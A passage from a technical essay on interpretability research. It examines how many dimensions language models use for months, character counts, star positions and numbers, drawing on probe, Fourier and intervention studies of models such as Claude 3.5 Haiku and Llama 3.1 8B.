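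For US states, the prompt was "The location of the US state" followed by a name. The strongest component mostly identified two-token names, such as West Virginia and North Dakota. Karkada and colleagues left it out, then compared the next components with the slow variations across the map that their theory predicts. The patterns were similar, but this is a weaker test than the one for months because the researchers chose the strength and decay of the states' kernel by eye instead of fitting them to text.

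### A character count in six dimensions

The six-dimensional curve for character counts comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose embedding width Anthropic has not published. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the model's states after layer 2 for each character count, and six components held 95 per cent of the variance in those averages.

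In another measurement of the same concept, the researchers trained 150 probes, one to recognise each count, and analysed their weights. Six components held only 82 per cent of the variance in these weights. The weights depend on the noise that the probes have to filter out as well as on the curve, so the two percentages need not agree. The noise is substantial, since the probes' typical error was about five characters, but the averages hide it.

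Interventions showed that the model uses the six dimensions. Removing the leading components from an early layer increased the prediction loss mainly where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the six-dimensional part of the state with the average for another character count. Doing this in three neighbouring layers for the last two tokens was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

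The model needs more than one dimension because it has to compare the count with the line width. If both lay on straight lines, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and their dot product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. If they lie on curves, a linear map can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger line width.

*Attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, perform this rotation. Before the rotation, the vectors for matching counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is almost parallel to a line width a little larger than itself, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. A rotation needs only two dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute the rest to the need to keep neighbouring counts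 distinct.

The way the model computes the count may also limit how many dimensions represent it. In the first layer, each relevant head's output lies almost along a line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added together. The outputs of the five main heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Five nearly straight outputs can span only about five dimensions, so the number of heads may affect the number of dimensions in early layers as much as the width does.

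The same model uses fewer dimensions for the number of characters remaining on the line. For values below 40, two components hold 92 per cent of the variance in the outputs of three heads. One of these heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of all three distinguishes them. The researchers attribute the lower dimension to the smaller range of values. This fits their packing model, but it doesn't rule out an eigenvalue account, because an exponential kernel over a shorter range also concentrates its variance in fewer waves. There is no corpus spectrum for either quantity that could settle the question, because character counts are not words in a co-occurrence table.

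### Stars as a test of the block rule

If the eigenvalue account extends to language models, items on a sphere should receive their dimensions in blocks of three, five and seven. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, provided data that can be used to test this. They put the names of 85 bright stars, 88 constellations and 15 other objects, such as galaxies, into 25 prompts about closeness in the night sky. One prompt was "the closest constellation to X is".

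A linear map was fitted in each layer of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. It predicted positions on the celestial sphere from the top principal components of the states at the last token, and was tested on an object left out of the fit. In the best layers of six models, the map explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variation in position, with median errors of 12° to 21°. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°.

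A sphere needs three dimensions, one more than a flat chart of celestial longitude and latitude. Such a chart would put objects just either side of the zero line of longitude at opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of this break in the top eight components, which favours the sphere.

The sphere's rank among the components depended strongly on the prompts. With general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the top eight components contained almost no information about position, and the top 32 contained only a weak trace. A model can still locate objects accurately when the sphere ranks low. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, had only a faint sphere, yet it placed over 70 per cent of the objects it was asked about within 1° of their true position.

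Storan and colleagues reanalysed the released states to look for the blocks. They averaged the states over the 25 prompts and, for each model, used the layer from which a linear map best recovered the positions. They then calculated how much of each component belonged to the spherical harmonics of each degree. For Mistral Large 2, they used layer 72, where components 1 to 4 were mostly degree one and components 5 to 8 mostly degree two, followed by degree three. Under exact symmetry, components 1 to 3 would be degree one, components 4 to 8 degree two, and components 9 to 15 degree three.

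Storan and colleagues attribute the fourth degree-one component to a direction that separates stars from constellations. This direction accounts for much of the first component and mixes with the sphere, so the sphere's three dimensions spread over four components. Degree-one patterns fill only three dimensions, so four perpendicular components can be at most 75 per cent degree-one on average. In the three best-aligned dimensions within the four, the objects' positions matched the true sphere with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

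This explains the extra component in the first block, but not the missing one in the second. With one dimension for the type of object, three for degree one and five for degree two, degree three should begin at component ten, but it appears after the eighth. The fifth degree-two dimension is probably mixed into later components. When the researchers searched components 5 to 12 to recover all five, the match was weaker (0.73, compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects).

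They report the same ordering by degree in five of the seven models. The blocks overlap in two of the five, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3, where a degree-two component ranks ahead of the last degree-one component. Almost any similarity that falls smoothly with distance would also put degree one first, so the sizes of the blocks are better evidence for the theory than their order. Equal variances within each block would be even stronger evidence.

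The data can't test the rule much further, because Berdnikov and Liokumovich released only 16 components for each layer. The first three blocks and the direction for object type would fill all 16 places, leaving no room for the nine dimensions of degree four. The components are also ranked by their spread over all 4,700 combinations of object and prompt, so the ranking reflects differences in wording as well as position in the sky. In layers 79 to 87 of Mistral Large 2, for example, a direction that depends on the last word of the prompt ranks near the top. This effect alone could keep a weak sky pattern out of the 16 components.

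### Text statistics for the sky

No spectrum of the models' own training text is available for the sky, but Storan and colleagues compared Mistral's states with their four star guides. They calculated how similarity changes with the angle between two objects for each, and the two curves had a correlation of 0.95.

Even such a high correlation leaves the weaker blocks poorly determined. Suppose one kernel has only degree one, while another also has degree two, with a quarter as much variance in each degree-two dimension as in each degree-one dimension. If we weight the whole sphere evenly, the two kernels have a correlation of 0.95, even though degree two accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in the second. The way the researchers selected the guides also favours a match.

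In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation between the co-occurrence of two objects and their closeness in the sky was only 0.01, partly because star names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually have other meanings. A single co-occurrence table for all of a model's training text might therefore predict a weak sphere or none. The eigenvalue account may need statistics that depend on context, such as those of stargazing guides, to explain why the sphere becomes prominent under prompts about the night sky.

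### Width without a controlled comparison

The seven star-map models have widths from 2,880 to 12,288, according to their public configuration files. The table compares these widths with how well, in Storan and colleagues' analysis, the angle between two objects predicts the similarity of their states.

| Model | Width | Layer | Similarity explained by angle (R²) | Components ordered by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
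| Qwen3-235B | 4,096 | 90 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | 12,288 | 72 | 0.49 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 46 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 62 | 0.44 | Yes, with some overlap |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 63 | 0.40 | Yes, with some overlap |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6,144 | 56 | 0.24 | Borderline |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 31 | 0.07 | No |

R² shows no steady trend with width. Mistral Large 2 is three times as wide as GLM-4.5-Air but has almost the same R². The narrowest model, gpt-oss, has the weakest sphere, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich point out that OpenAI trained it on text in a special conversation format, although using that format for the prompts made the sphere even weaker. The seven models also differ in training text, depth and architecture, so the table can't isolate the effect of width.

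Karkada and colleagues found similar maps of the US states in Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces vectors of 768 numbers. This isn't a controlled comparison either, because EmbeddingGemma comes from a later family of models and has a different purpose, representing whole texts. None of the measurements described here compares models of different widths trained on the same text, or follows a concept through successive *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training).

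The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI would allow both comparisons. Their widths range from 512 to 5,120, and EleutherAI trained them on the same text in the same order, saving 154 checkpoints of each. Two of the models have the same width, 2,048, but different depths, which would help separate the effects of width and depth. EleutherAI also released the training text, so researchers could measure the months' kernel in it.

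Using the same prompts for every model, researchers could measure how much of the variance among the months each frequency explains, and check whether wider models add weaker waves in the order the eigenvalues predict. They could use the checkpoints to test whether the once-a-year pair also appears before the twice-a-year pair during training.

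## Arithmetic: frequencies chosen by a task or by the decimal system

Text usually favours slow waves, so a slow wave in a model could come either from the text or from how the model processes it. Modular addition helps to separate these causes because its numbers form a cycle, like the months, but researchers can include every sum equally often. In addition modulo 113, for example, numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

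### Sums that favour no frequency

In the full table of 113 × 113 sums, each pair of inputs appears once. Each input also appears once with each answer, because for any a and c exactly one b satisfies a + b = c. Every pair of numbers therefore co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, so every entry of M\* is zero and the structure of addition is visible only in triples.

The triples also give us no way to rank the frequencies. If we multiply every number by 5, each correct sum becomes another correct sum (2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10 + 15 = 25). The table stays the same, but the wave that goes round the loop once becomes the wave that goes round five times. Because 113 is prime, we can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other by choosing the right multiplier, so no property of the complete table can make one stronger than another. The spectrum of these data is therefore flat, and we can't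 use it to predict which frequencies a network keeps or how many.

The same argument applies to months. Multiplying by 5 modulo 12 exchanges the once-a-year wave with the five-times-a-year wave. If a network learned months only from a complete table of month sums, nothing in the table would favour the calendar circle over one on which neighbours are five months apart.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves addition modulo 113. For a frequency k, the network represents each input as an angle, combines the two angles, and gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

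cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer has the highest score at every frequency. With a single frequency, though, the nearest wrong answer scores almost as much. Adding up several frequencies widens the gap, as this calculation with equal weights shows:

| Frequencies used | Dimensions | Best wrong answer (correct answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 0.983 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 10 | 0.52 |
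| All 56 | 112 | −0.01 |

The third row lists the key frequencies of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. These frequencies separate the answers far better than the five slowest waves do, with the same number of dimensions. The network was 128 dimensions wide, enough for all 56 frequencies, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain why it used so few frequencies.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, then proved that the largest-margin solution for a different network uses every frequency. The largest margin is the largest gap between correct and wrong answers for a given size of weights. The network has one hidden layer, a squaring nonlinearity and, for modulus 113, at least 448 hidden units. The theorem gives 112 dimensions, while the earlier finding gives about 10 for the same table of sums. The two results don't contradict each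 other, because the theorem depends on that architecture and on a particular measure of weight size.

### About ten dimensions for multiplication

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of transformer, again of width 128, on modular multiplication. For each modulus, they trained it from ten random starting points and counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the embeddings' variance.

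| Modulus | Average components | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 9.6 | 7–13 |
| 143 | 10.9 | 8–14 |
| 154 | 10.1 | 9–12 |
| 165 | 10.0 | 9–11 |

The modulus grows by almost half from the first row to the last, but the average barely changes. The strongest frequencies differ between random initializations, so the initialization affects which frequencies the network keeps much more than how many dimensions they fill.

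For a prime modulus, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For a composite modulus such as 165, some non-zero numbers share a factor with the modulus, and multiplying by these loses information. The numbers fall into eight groups according to their greatest common divisor with 165. Chen and colleagues found separate Fourier patterns within these groups. In the largest group, which has 80 numbers, 8 of the 79 available frequencies accounted for 97 per cent of the strength.

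Pairwise co-occurrence could reveal the groups but not these patterns. If an input is a multiple of 3, the product is too, but it is equally likely to be any multiple of 3. The table for 165 therefore does not distinguish between members of a group, and would place the 165 numbers on only eight points, which span at most seven dimensions.

The arithmetic can be done with fewer than ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues note that any set of frequencies that distinguishes all the items is enough, and for a prime modulus a single frequency does that. The number probably reflects a balance between clear answers and small weights. Their runs can't confirm this, because they all used the same width, weight decay and fraction of the table for training. Chen and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, since they did not alter the embeddings to see whether the answers changed.

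### Periods of two, five and ten in text

In language models, the frequencies in number embeddings hardly vary from one model to another. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which has its own token in Llama 3. It found sharp peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, whereas a co-occurrence kernel that fades steadily with distance would favour slow waves across the whole range. The peaks appeared in transformers, other kinds of language model, older word embeddings and a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

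Round numbers probably explain the peaks in the spectrum of the count, meaning how often each number appears. If multiples of 10 are more common than their neighbours, the count rises at every tenth number, which produces power at period 10 and at its fractions, including 5 and 2. The count has only one dimension despite its many peaks, because it is a single value for each number.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that eight models from the OLMo, Llama and Phi families had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Embeddings of random words showed no such agreement. In models trained on modular arithmetic, changing the random initialization is enough to change the dominant frequencies, so the agreement among these eight models points to a common cause, such as decimal notation in their training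 text. Several frequencies can share a direction, so 63 is not a count of dimensions.

### Strong waves and unreadable digits

A peak at period 10 suggests that a model represents the last digit of each number. Fu and colleagues prove that this inference can fail. For a period T, they sort the N numbers by their remainder after division by T and take the average embedding of each group. The total Fourier power at period T and its fractions is

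Φ = N × (average squared distance of the group averages from the overall average)

If Φ is zero, all the group averages coincide, and the paper concludes that no linear probe can beat chance. This holds for the paper's logistic regression but is slightly too strong in general, because a different linear rule can partly separate two lopsided groups with the same average.

The more important half of the theorem is that a large Φ doesn't make the remainders readable. The simplest example is a number line, with each number placed at its own value. The ten last-digit groups have different averages, and stretching the line makes Φ as large as we like. But the digits repeat in order along the line, and a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, so it gets at most 10.9 per cent of the 1,000 numbers right, barely better than guessing. Fourier power measures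 only how far apart the groups are, while readability depends on that distance relative to the spread within each group.

Trained networks show the same gap. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters and a width of 1,024 on 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. The transformer scored 85 on last digits. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored at chance, although it had more power at period 10. Its embeddings varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlapped.

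The researchers then altered the training text to find out where the readable digits come from. The peaks survived every change, but the transformer's scores did not:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at a time | 77.2 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
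| Numbers exchanged with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

In the last row, numbers keep their overall frequencies but have no relation to the words around them. Their entries in M\* are then zero, so the eigenvalue account predicts no dimensions for them, which fits the score. The account doesn't predict the remaining peaks, because M\* divides out how common each word is. A language model still has to learn which numbers are common, and these models use the same embeddings to score possible next tokens.

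The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that text statistics shape the geometry, since the scores fall as more of the co-occurrence between numbers and their surroundings is removed. But the experiment counts against the stronger claim that the geometry is largely independent of architecture. The LSTM, trained on the same text at the same width, scored at chance, and adding residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) raised its score to 39. Changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72. Word2vec reached only 29 on the same text.

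These scores don't count dimensions. Ten digit groups can be perfectly readable whether their averages lie along a single line, provided each group is tightly clustered, or span as many as nine dimensions. Width alone doesn't determine the scores. Llama 3 8B and Falcon-Mamba 7B both have a width of 4,096, but they scored 99.8 and 48.5 on remainders after division by 3. Their training text and architecture both differ, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

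### Notation as part of the task

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, which removes the influence of ordinary text. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the networks learned clear periods of 2, 5 and 10 with every optimiser they tried. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the frequencies varied with the optimiser and the random initialisation, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

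The split makes each output token a sum modulo 1,000, sometimes plus a carried 1. A single-token sum below 1,000 never wraps around, so the task does not favour a period that divides 1,000. In a further test with six-digit numbers, three-digit tokens produced the decimal periods and six-digit tokens did not, although the width and kind of problem were the same. How numbers are split into tokens can therefore determine whether these periods appear.

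Changing the number base changed the periods. Networks trained on base-15 addition learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained on base-16 addition learned no remainders and had peaks at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the bases' factors. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way. This explanation may be incomplete, because addition modulo 113 can't be split either, and networks still learn clean waves for it.

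*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct count for decimal digits. It compared two small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. One was trained on written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy. The other was trained only on problems and answers and stayed below 1 per cent.

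In the successful model's final layer, a constant and five waves were enough to reconstruct the ten digits. Two of the waves have period 10, two have period 5 and one has period 2, so the digits occupy five of a possible nine dimensions. In the first three principal components, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, like the two ends of a prism. The unsuccessful model showed no obvious pattern. The two models had the same architecture, but the intermediate steps changed the training text as well as the computation the model learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

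### Month sums on number planes

Calendar questions are also arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers them by ordinary addition instead of rotating around the month circle, which would be the more obvious method. Asked which month is six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February.

The month circle is present at the token for August, but the researchers could not find it at the last token of the question, where the model combines the two inputs in layer 18. A circle for the answer appeared there only in layers 22 to 25. To test what the model represents at layer 18, they copied part of its internal state from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying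 from a month question into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month.

The researchers then trained probes on ordinary addition to find planes in which the sum goes round with a given period. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 worked well. Moving the state within these planes also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had not been trained on such questions. The researchers had to enlarge the values in the planes tenfold for this to work, so other directions probably contribute too.

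Just 28 of the layer's neurons, about 0.2 per cent, do much of the calculation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. They form one cluster for each period, and each cluster writes to its own plane. Two of the neurons handle the period-2 wave. Without these two, the model shifted towards months next to the correct one. The model uses this weak wave to tell neighbouring months apart, but a variance threshold would probably discard it.

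The researchers also looked for subspaces that carry the inputs and the answer, trying up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays and up to sixteen for hours and addition. They reported the size that worked best, which was usually the largest they tried, so eight and sixteen are limits of the search rather than measured dimensions. The study tested only one model, and only on questions that count forwards.

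### Sharper planes after fine-tuning

If the model relies on the decimal planes, training it on month questions should improve those planes. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions with sums up to 24 and tested it on sums up to 96. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. At layer 18, the fit between the model's states and ideal circles (R²) rose by an average of 0.23 for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, compared with an average change of about 0.04 for other periods.

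A better fit means the states lie closer to their ideal positions, not that they occupy more dimensions. Fine-tuning strengthened waves the model already had and didn't add one with a period of 12, even though every question was about months.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the model only for moving its states towards ideal circles, not for correct answers. They used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and for the number of months to add. Period 2 takes one dimension and the others take two each, so each input takes seven dimensions and the two together take fourteen. Accuracy reached 73.3 per cent, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

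The fourteen dimensions still don't account for the improvement. Copying only the sharpened planes into the original model raised its accuracy by one percentage point. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the planes evidently changed other directions that the model needs.

Todd and colleagues ran a similar test on line breaks, which also gives a second dimension count for that task. In Llama 3.1 8B, three principal components held 96.8 per cent of the variance among the average states for 1 to 150 characters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it took six components to reach 95 per cent over the same range. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause. In Llama, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 while barely changing the shape of the curve. Training on the shape alone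 produced a much cleaner helix but a larger error than ordinary fine-tuning, at 7.3 characters.

### Dimensions that months share with numbers

The decimal planes make it hard to say which dimensions belong to the months. The planes of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 contribute seven dimensions if we count every direction in which the twelve starting months differ, but none if we count only directions that the model uses only for months, because it also uses these planes for addition. Adding separate counts for months, weekdays, hours and numbers would count the same planes four times.

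The limit of eleven dimensions for the months also changes at layer 18, where the model represents the sums 9 and 21 differently, although both will become September. Starting months from 1 to 12 and additions of up to 24 months give 35 different sums, which could span 34 dimensions. Averaging the states by answer would merge these sums and hide the directions that separate them.

A Fourier analysis can hide the sharing. Suppose the month numbers 1 to 12 lie on a circle of period 10, so that January coincides with November and February with December. If we analyse these points as a twelve-month cycle, 91 per cent of their variance falls in the once-a-year wave. If the circle has period 5 instead, 59 per cent falls in the twice-a-year wave and 27 per cent in the three-times-a-year wave. The period-2 wave is the same as the calendar's alternating wave. Decimal planes can therefore look like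 the first few modes of a calendar kernel, even though they come from the way we write numbers.

Researchers can distinguish the calendar circle from the decimal planes by checking whether January lies closer to December, its neighbor on the calendar, or to November, whose number (11) ends in the same digit as January's. They can also test whether probes trained on plain numbers work on months. The calendar circle is at the month's own token and the decimal planes are at the end of the question, so a variance count at the month's token doesn't apply to the decimal planes.

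Sharing also affects the competition for dimensions, because the decimal planes are useful for all kinds of addition and the model can use them for months without giving months dimensions of their own. The months' co-occurrence spectrum could predict the circle at the month token without predicting these seven dimensions.
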